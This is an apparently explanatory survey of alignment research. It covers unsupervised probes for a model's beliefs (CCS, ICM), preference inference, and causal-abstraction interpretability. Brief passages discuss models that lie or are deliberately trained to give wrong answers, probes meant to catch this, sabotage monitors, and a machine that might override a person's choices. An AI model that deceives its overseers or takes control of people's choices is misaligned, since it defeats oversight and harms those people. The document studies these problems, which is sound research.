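Researchers can train a probe on statements they know to be true or false, but Burns and colleagues wanted a method for cases where people can't supply reliable labels. A model that learns to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. They gave the example of an agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other. Its messages would be unreliable, but its activations might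 still represent whether it is lying. A probe trained on human labels could have the same problem as a model that imitates people, because it might learn to predict what people think is true.

Burns and colleagues' proposal was a partial, practical approach to a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features of a language model to be as consistent under negation. They therefore thought a search for consistent features would have a good chance of finding the model's representation of truth.

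### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions. The researchers write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one is true.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so the researchers remove its effect before they train the probe. In this step, called normalization, they subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from the activations of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. Suppose that true "yes" texts lie at 6 along some direction and false ones at 4, while true "no" texts lie at −4 and false ones at −6. If half the correct answers are "yes", the averages are 5 and −5. After subtraction, every true text lies at 1 and every false text at −1, whichever word it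 ends with.

Write p_yes for the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" text and p_no for the one it gives to the "no" text. The CCS loss for a question is the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p_yes − (1 − p_no)]²

confidence = [the smaller of p_yes and p_no]²

The consistency term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero if the probe is certain that one of the texts is false. Training adjusts θ and b to make the average loss over all questions as low as possible. Some examples show why the method needs both terms:

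| p_yes | p_no | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency term by giving 0.5 to every text, or on the confidence term by giving 0 to every text. Burns and colleagues recognized these degenerate solutions and combined the terms to exclude them.

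They also knew that the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". To answer a question, the method averages p_yes and 1 − p_no and checks whether the result is above one half. But a probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss as one that gives 0.9 and 0.1, so a probe that gets every answer wrong can have as low a loss as one that gets every answer right. They measured accuracy both ways round and reported the higher figure. In an appendix, they suggest settling the direction without labels by using questions that combine two others with "and".

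### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging reviews, classifying topics and completing stories. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Asking the model directly, with an adjustment to balance its answers, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Across different wordings of the prompt, the accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as that of direct questioning.

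One experiment came closer to testing the method's purpose. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, hoping the model would imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of direct answers from one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is some evidence that a probe can keep working when a model's output gets worse. It is weaker evidence about how probes handle false outputs, because the unusual prompt may simply have confused the model. A series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues did not test models that actively lie, since they knew of no suitable test.

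They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied it to the difference between the two sets of activations in each contrast pair. PCA doesn't use the CCS loss, yet it reached 70.1 per cent, about one point less than CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is easy to find in a model. The result also raised the possibility that the loss contributed little.

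### A perfect score from coin tosses

The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues concerns any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. The rule could depend on the correct answer, on the length of the question or on nothing at all. Consider a probe with

p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h.

Its loss is zero, and its answers are exactly the values of h.

The following table uses four questions and labels each one by tossing a coin, with 1 for heads:

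| Question | Correct answer | Coin, h | p_yes | p_no | Consistency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Is steam colder than ice? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | 0² = 0 |

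The probe is right about cats and steam and wrong about the other two, but no probe can have a lower loss. Four questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and all of them give a loss of zero. Only the correct labelling and its exact reverse would be useful. Burns and colleagues trained a typical probe on about 600 questions, for which the number of possible labellings has 181 digits.

The loss allows this because it compares only the two answers to the same question. No term connects the answer about cats with the answer about Paris, so a probe can be perfectly consistent on each question and still follow no sensible rule across questions.

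Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes that output any probabilities. It uses a corrected confidence term because the original is small only when p_yes or p_no is near 0, which pushes the probe's outputs downwards. The corrected term is the square of the smallest of p_yes, p_no, 1 − p_yes and 1 − p_no.

The theorem is that any probe can be changed to give any chosen list of answers without changing its loss. The change replaces p_yes with 1 − p_yes and p_no with 1 − p_no wherever the probe's answer differs from the one on the list, and leaves its other outputs as they are.

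For example, suppose p_yes is 0.8 and p_no is 0.3. The average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 is 0.75, so the probe's answer is "yes". The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the corrected confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. After the replacement, p_yes is 0.2 and p_no is 0.7. The average is now 0.25, so the answer is "no". The terms are (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is still 0.05.

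### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems prove only that these probes exist, not that training would find one or that one could be linear.

The restriction to linear probes excludes a great deal. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) works out what the consistency term requires of a linear probe without the constant b. Since σ(a) = 1 − σ(c) only when a = −c, the ideal direction must satisfy

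θ · φ(yes text) = −θ · φ(no text)

for every contrast pair. The two texts have to lie on opposite sides of the boundary and at the same distance from it. A linear probe can therefore follow a coin only if the activations contain a direction that switches sides in step with the coin. On new questions, no direction will do this if the model has no information about the coin.

So the theorems do not refute Burns and colleagues' bet, if one reads it as a prediction about what language models happen to contain, but they do show that the loss itself gives no reason to expect training to find a model's beliefs. If training does find them, the reason must lie in the model, the prompt or the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues see no sound argument that any of these will favour beliefs over other prominent features.

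### Bananas, sheds and Alice

They tested this on T5-11B (11 billion parameters), T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions) and Chinchilla-70B (70 billion parameters). They ran CCS, PCA and a simple clustering method from 50 random starting points each. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues had trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

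The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The task was to tell whether each review was positive. On Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised methods had done well on the original reviews, but their accuracy fell to chance (50 per cent) on the altered ones. PCA and clustering had learned to tell which word had been added. So had many of the CCS probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy. Whether a CCS probe learned this depended only on its random starting point.

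At first sight, the consistency term should have prevented this. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" would give them the same probability. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest an explanation. A model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two things is the case. Take the two things to be that the text calls the review positive and that it ends in "Banana":

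| | Text calls the review positive | Text calls the review negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Banana" | 0 | 1 |
| Ends in "Shed" | 1 | 0 |

This combined feature has opposite values for the two texts in each pair, and the random word determines which text gets the 1. A probe that measures this feature is consistent and confident. It is the probe from the first theorem with a random word in place of the coin. Earlier research had found evidence that language models represent such combinations.

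The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. This happened after one mention of her opinion in Chinchilla-70B and T5-11B, but only after several in T5-FLAN-XXL, which suggests that training to follow instructions helps without removing the problem. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain the right answer.

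Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may have detected only whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched, rather than what Alice believes.

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying short texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It never stated her opinion on the question being asked. Nearly half the CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, and most did well on other topics. PCA and clustering stayed accurate, as did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL. This is the weakest of the three results, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models.

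### Sensitivity to the prompt and agreement with PCA

The remaining two experiments added no distraction. Farquhar and colleagues first tried three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked whether an answer was true. Another told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths, and the third attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla-70B, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the others, especially for PCA and clustering. On T5-11B, most results were close to chance with every prompt. If a probe detected a model's beliefs, an instruction to read questions literally should make little difference. A researcher without labels also could not tell which prompt to use.

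The last experiment compared CCS with PCA question by question. Two methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree on 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions if their errors were unrelated. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

Laurito and colleagues offer a reason. Let X and Y be the positions of the "yes" text and the "no" text along some direction. Normalization makes both averages zero, so the variance of the difference is

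Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two parts are large when texts lie far from the boundary, which makes a probe confident. The last part adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes a probe consistent. A direction with a low CCS loss therefore tends to have high variance, which is what PCA maximizes. In practice, searching for consistency is close to searching for whatever differs most between the two texts.

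Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as sanity checks for later methods. A researcher adds a feature unrelated to the correct answer, trains the probe, and measures its accuracy on both the correct answers and the added feature. The second measurement is needed because a probe that scores 50 per cent on the correct answers could have learned nothing or could be detecting "Banana" perfectly. Measuring accuracy separately for different groups of questions also helps, since an average over all topics would have partly hidden the errors about companies.

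### More consistency and better normalization

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Roger built several different probes in 2023 that all had a low CCS loss and high accuracy, so probes that do well on both may still measure different things. Levinstein and Herrmann found in the same year that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

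One response is to add more conditions, such as requiring beliefs to be consistent under "and" as well as "not", so that "A and B" is true only when A and B both are. This would probably exclude Banana and Shed, since a random word at the end of a compound question has no connection with the words at the end of its parts. But representing what other people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. The beliefs of a political movement or a superstitious person can follow the same logical rules as the truth, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that further consistency conditions would not exclude them.

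Burns suggested that a model may contain only a few features that resemble truth, in which case researchers could list them and identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short, because a model has to represent so many groups and famous people, but neither side had counted such features.

Laurito and colleagues changed the normalization instead. They average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair, group pairs with similar averages, and normalize each group separately. In the Banana group, every text that calls its review positive has the value 0 for the combined feature, and every text that calls it negative has the value 1. Subtracting the group's average for each kind of text therefore removes the feature. Truth remains because each pair contains one true text and one false one, so truth doesn't affect how the pairs are grouped.

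On film reviews with random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on the model Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 per cent and of PCA from 51 to 81 per cent. A probe trained with labels reached 94 per cent. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing. Making that distinction was a large part of what Burns and colleagues wanted.

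Testing for that distinction requires a model whose output is known to differ from what it represents. In 2024, Mallen and colleagues built such models, which they called "quirky". They trained each one to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes could often recover the correct answer even when the prompt contained Bob's name, but the most successful probes had learned from labelled examples.

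### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, addressed the gap between questions directly. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), doesn't use a probe. It searches for a complete set of labels for a dataset and then trains the model on them. The score of a set of labels D is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that both have the label "true". P(D), called mutual predictability, is the sum over all examples of

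log p(label | example, all the other labelled examples)

where the probabilities come from the model. The constant α sets the balance and usually starts at 50.

Suppose the model sees three of four labeled examples and predicts the label of the fourth, for each example in turn. If it gives every label a probability of 0.9, P(D) is 4 · log 0.9, or about −0.42. If it gives every label 0.6, P(D) is about −2.04. Labels chosen by tossing a coin would normally score badly, because three of them don't help predict the fourth. The CCS loss didn't connect questions in this way.

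Mutual predictability also has a degenerate solution, because identical labels are easy to predict. The score includes a count of contradictions to rule this out. When the researchers removed this count in a task that involved judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the search almost always ended in identical labels.

A realistic dataset has too many possible sets of labels for any computer to try them all, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. ICM keeps the new labels if the score rises. It may also keep them if the score falls, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, because accepting some lower scores helps the search escape from a poor start.

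The results were much better than those of CCS:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Comparing replies for helpfulness and harmlessness | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels to score replies, then used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another reward model was used to evaluate both assistants, so the result depends partly on how well that model measures quality.

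They present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection of Farquhar and colleagues. It answers the coin-toss example, but it is less clear that it answers the Alice example, since many unwanted rules are also easy to predict. For example, every maths problem might come with an answer suggested by a professor who is often wrong. The rule "true if it agrees with the professor" never produces a contradiction, because two different answers to a problem can't both match the professor's. Once a model has seen a few labels that follow this rule, it can predict the rest. The score rewards a rule that the model finds coherent, and the correct rule may not be the only one.

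Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance at identifying the poem this person would prefer, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involved the sun. The researchers therefore expect that people will still have to check whether a model has interpreted an instruction as they intended.

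Other methods may have the same weakness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that debate and simple bootstrapping, in which a model builds on its own earlier answers, also amount to searching for coherent answers, and that the quantity they optimize is closely related to ICM's score.

### Tests in 2026

Unsupervised methods can now match correct labels on some benchmarks, but none has proved reliable when another feature is more prominent than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. In one of the prompting methods, the model labels examples, is shown its own labels, and then labels the examples again. An earlier paper, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised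 techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues), found that this method gave labels of similar accuracy to ICM's with much less compute.

The researchers also trained probes on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would work on harder ones.

One set of tests gave the 8-billion-parameter model two solutions to a maths problem, one right and one wrong. Adding to the prompt that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This fits the idea that the loss of accuracy depends on how prominent a feature is to the model. Normalizing by groups, as Laurito and colleagues proposed, did not appreciably improve results in the professor test, possibly because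 the professor named a different number each time, so the prompts did not form two clear groups.

Another dataset contained political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. The methods predicted leaning when the prompt was about leaning, but nearly all of them still predicted leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about accuracy. This is closer to a practical case than Banana and Shed, because the researchers had not inserted the distracting feature.

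Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportion of correct answers. CCS needs a mixture because normalization subtracts the average. In the numerical example above, if every correct answer were "yes", every "yes" text would lie at 6, the average would also be 6, and subtraction would leave 0. As expected, CCS and PCA did worse when trained only on correct maths solutions. But when trained only on incorrect ones, which should cause the same problem, they did about as well as with a mixture, or better. The researchers found this surprising.

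The proportion matters for safety because most of the examples given to a sabotage monitor would be innocent. One test used sequences of computer commands, with at least 99 per cent of the training examples safe. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so chance would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1. None of the methods that learned from these examples exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on easy questions reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

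The third challenge mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. Several methods were accurate on the maths, but all were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Combining many probes, or training one probe with both easy labelled questions and the CCS loss, helped in some tests and failed in others.

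These tests used Llama 3.1, which is far behind the strongest models of 2026. A more capable model might represent truth more prominently, or represent other people's opinions better. Canavan and colleagues also left out methods that retrain the model, so they did not test ICM in its main form.

They expect failures to go unnoticed in practice, because people would use an unsupervised method mainly where they have no correct answers to check it against. Even in their own tests, they used the correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

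## Preference inference and interpretability definitions that almost anything satisfies

A probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss even if a coin toss decides its answers. Two other problem statements in alignment are at least as permissive. One is to infer what a person wants from what they do, and the other is to identify which algorithm a neural network runs. Researchers have proved for each that almost any answer meets the stated conditions.

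### Explaining behaviour by a planner and a reward

Designers who write a reward function by hand tend to leave things out, such as vases. Inverse reinforcement learning methods instead infer the reward function from people's behaviour. Most of these methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, for example because they are short-sighted or forgetful.

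Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could infer what people want without first knowing how rational they are. In their model, a person's policy π gives the action they take in every situation. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward together explain the behaviour if

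p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine is given the person's whole policy from the start, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. More observation therefore can't help, and the only task left is to choose between explanations of that policy.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. By an earlier result from Everitt and co-authors, a machine that can't rule out any reward function can do very badly. Whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

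Such results are common when a problem statement includes no assumptions. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. The task is then to find the simplest planner and reward for which p(R) = π.

### Five explanations of a packet of crisps

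As an invented example, suppose that Mia buys crisps whenever she walks past a snack machine, but never gets up from her desk to buy any. She has two possible actions, to buy or not to buy. In fact she would rather not eat crisps, and gives in when she sees them. The first row of the table gives this explanation, and the others fit her behaviour equally well:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | How to help Mia |
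|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 1 for not buying, 0 for buying | Takes the higher reward, but always buys at the machine | Move the machine out of sight |
| No wishes | 0 for everything | Buys at the machine and not at the desk, whatever the reward | Nothing helps or harms her |
| Wants exactly what she does | 1 for buying at the machine and for not buying at the desk, 0 otherwise | Takes the higher reward | Leave her alone |
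| Wants the opposite of what she does | −1 for buying at the machine and for not buying at the desk, 0 otherwise | Takes the lower reward | Stop her at the machine and make her buy at the desk |
| Temptation with the signs reversed | −1 for not buying, 0 for buying | Takes the lower reward, but always buys at the machine | Bring crisps to her desk |

The second, third and fourth rows are the degenerate solutions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In the fourth row, Mia is perfectly anti-rational and fails at everything she tries to do. The fifth row negates both parts of the true explanation, so the two changes cancel out.

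### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Anyone who has a planner and a reward that explain Mia's behaviour can run one on the other and obtain her policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The three degenerate solutions are barely longer than that, because a programmer can build each of them from the policy with a few lines of code. Write K for the length of the shortest program. Then for every p and R that explain π,

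K(planner that always outputs π, zero reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the small cost of the extra lines. The same holds for the other two degenerate solutions. The fifth explanation is about as long as the first, since it needs only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what Mia wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. To separate wishes from mistakes, an explanation must specify how large each mistake is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy includes the price someone would pay but not how much of that price is an error. People's judgements about such errors differ between cultures and even change with the order of the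 questions, so a true explanation probably contains information that the policy lacks. The evidence for this is qualitative. But if the conjecture is false, the true explanation is still only as short as the degenerate ones.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true explanation, but only if they already knew that explanation. Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate solutions can remain near the minimum complexity even when the measure counts a program's running time. A rule that the planner and the reward must be equally complex would exclude the three solutions in the table, but it would allow mixtures, such as a fixed policy in some situations and, in the others, a reward for doing whatever the person did.

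*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem to one in physics, where general relativity has a less likely rival that makes identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, so it doesn't matter in practice which is right. A machine that only had to predict Mia's purchases could likewise use any row of the table. But a machine that acts on her behalf must use the reward, which differs between rows.

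### What it costs to assume how people choose

Armstrong and Mindermann think the remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. A machine can't learn these from behaviour. People do infer each other's wishes and often agree about them, so they must already share some such assumptions.

A common choice is noisy rationality, under which people take an action *a* with probability

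P(a) ∝ exp(value of a)

so that better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen. This excludes the anti-rational Mia. It also excludes the real one. Suppose she buys crisps on eight out of ten walks past the machine. Buying is then four times as likely as not buying, and the model concludes that she values it more by log 4, or about 1.39. More data would make the machine more confident of this wrong answer, because the model treats a systematic mistake as a preference.

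Evans and co-authors have built particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This can work for biases that somebody has thought to include. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising, starts with noisy rationality and lets the planner adapt to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

Assuming that people are irrational can also lead a machine to interfere with their choices. If the machine's estimate of what Mia wants implies that she is failing to get it, the machine can raise her expected reward by taking control of her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this in an appendix, and note that their model includes no concept of mental integrity or self-determination that would count against such interference.

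They also suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, and the better hand takes the money. She may want to win, and think from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, its code could show which reward she has, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and the variables in a brain or a neural network don't come with labels.

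### When a network counts as running an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal way to assign such labels. Beckers and Halpern developed it for causal models in general, and Geiger and co-authors applied it to neural networks. It is a stricter test than probing, which can detect information that the network never uses. Researchers have to change the supposed variable and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

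Suppose a network reads four letters and answers whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. Here are two algorithms for the task:

- The matching algorithm first works out whether the first two letters match, stores the answer, and then compares it with the last two letters.
- The copying algorithm stores the first letter and does everything else in one later step.

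They give the same answers on every input, so researchers compare them by intervention. They run the algorithm on a base input, replace the stored value with the one from a second input, called the source, and let it finish. For the base AABB, which normally gives "true":

| Source | Matching algorithm | Copying algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| DEFF | false | false |
| DDEF | true | false |

With DDEF, the matching algorithm replaces "they match" with "they match", so nothing changes. The copying algorithm replaces A with D, which does not match the second letter.

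To do the same in a network, researchers must know which activations hold the stored value. Since a network may spread one value over many activations, they use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between the two inputs, apply the map in reverse and let the network finish running. Under the usual definition, the network implements the algorithm if some map makes the network's output match the algorithm's for every such swap. In practice, researchers train the map on many swaps and report its accuracy on new ones.

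### Any algorithm fits any network

Researchers have mostly used rotations as alignment maps, which are linear, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

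- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that does the algorithm's computation itself. Every input produces different activations, so the map can give each input its own code in every position of the new list. For example, it could turn AABB into (17, 17) and DDEF into (42, 42). Replacing the first number in AABB's code with the one from DDEF's gives (42, 17). No ordinary input produces this combination, so in reverse the map can send it to any unused setting of the activations. The matching algorithm requires "true" here, so the map sends (42,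 17) to a setting that makes the network output "true". For the copying algorithm, it sends (42, 17) to a setting that produces "false". The map can do this for every combination, and the network only has to be capable of giving both answers.

Such a map amounts to an enormous lookup table, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. So Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved a version of the matching task that used lists of numbers instead of letters. With linear maps, accuracy for the matching algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished using the stored value by then. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still exceeded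 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 for guessing.

The copying algorithm scored near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers think the map had too little capacity. The score was over 99 per cent on a training set of 1,000 swaps but no more than 55 per cent on one of 1.28 million.

Further tests used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, that person must be Juana. The proposed algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and reached 100 per cent on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training,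 but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the beginning. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

In a further experiment, the researchers chose the algorithm that each network would learn. Two formulas, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)", always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained a network to follow the first. From the second layer on, linear maps fitted the first algorithm perfectly, while the second reached only about 75 per cent. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. Researchers wanted the definition to identify the algorithm a network had learned, and in this case the unrestricted version could not.

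### Restricting the map

The obvious defence is to allow only linear maps. Linear maps distinguished the two formulas, and on the largest Pythia model their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did. Sutter and colleagues find this defence intuitively appealing but say they can't support it with a formal argument. They advise researchers to decide case by case whether to expect a linear representation. If there is no reason to expect one, researchers must trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to do that.

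Researchers disagree about whether networks represent their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a non-linear form, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do. This somewhat supports the restriction, but less than it seems to if most of the searches used linear maps. The paper also differs from Sutter and colleagues on how to classify the circle in which language models represent the days of the week, which it counts as linear with several dimensions and they count as non-linear.

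Another defence is to require the map to work on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing the maps, even complex maps failed on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one reasonably accurate. This looks like a better safeguard than a limit on complexity, because it ruled out maps for the untrained model, which everyone would agree are wrong. Passing the test doesn't by itself show that a map identifies the right algorithm, since several algorithms might pass.

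### Linear maps in 2026

Later work has weakened the first defence. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. This requires one direction in the activations that separates the inputs into two groups and another that controls the output. The two directions can be unrelated, provided that the groups are compact and far enough apart.

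For example, let *g* be −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman. Let *n* control the verb, so that the model writes "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so *n* = −1 for both. The model never uses *g* to choose the verb. Now take the linear map

u = g, w = n − g.

The map sends the man to (−1, 0) and the woman to (1, −2). Replacing the man's *u* with the woman's gives (1, 0). Inverting the map then gives g = 1 and n = w + g = 1, so the model writes "are" after "the man". The test therefore makes the model appear to choose between singular and plural verbs by gender.

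The researchers trained maps of this kind on a real language model and obtained the effect. Nobody would believe the model uses that algorithm, so this case is harmless. Their second, more troubling case involves an existing benchmark, which had proposed that language models add two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. Earlier researchers could not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but a slightly more flexible linear map found it. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Yet when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map had identified, the model still added correctly 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This is strong evidence that the model does not need those dimensions to add, even though changing them can change its answers. It is not proof, because a network can sometimes compensate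 for a deleted part.

Some researchers now write the restriction into the definition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps of limited size, which can't stretch their inputs. This may not be enough to exclude unused variables. *Parasite Features* includes a similar theorem, under stricter conditions, for rotations, which don't stretch their inputs either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't determine where a network holds each variable.

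### The assumption that nobody wrote down

Researchers who inferred preferences assumed that people mostly try to get what they want and make recognizable kinds of mistakes. Neither the equation p(R) = π nor a preference for short programs includes this assumption. Researchers who used causal abstraction assumed that a network holds its variables in a simple form. Their software searched only among rotations, so the results looked meaningful even though the definition allowed far more. In both cases, the condition that a solver would have to meet left out the assumption that provided most of the constraint.

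Once researchers write such an assumption down, they can ask whether it is true. For networks, they can partly check this by testing a map on new names or deleting the dimensions it identifies. For Mia, they can't test the assumption against her behaviour, because all five explanations predict the same behaviour. They could ask her whether she regrets the crisps, but her answer is also behaviour, and they would need a further assumption about when to believe her.

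## What AI solvers did with precisely stated mathematics problems

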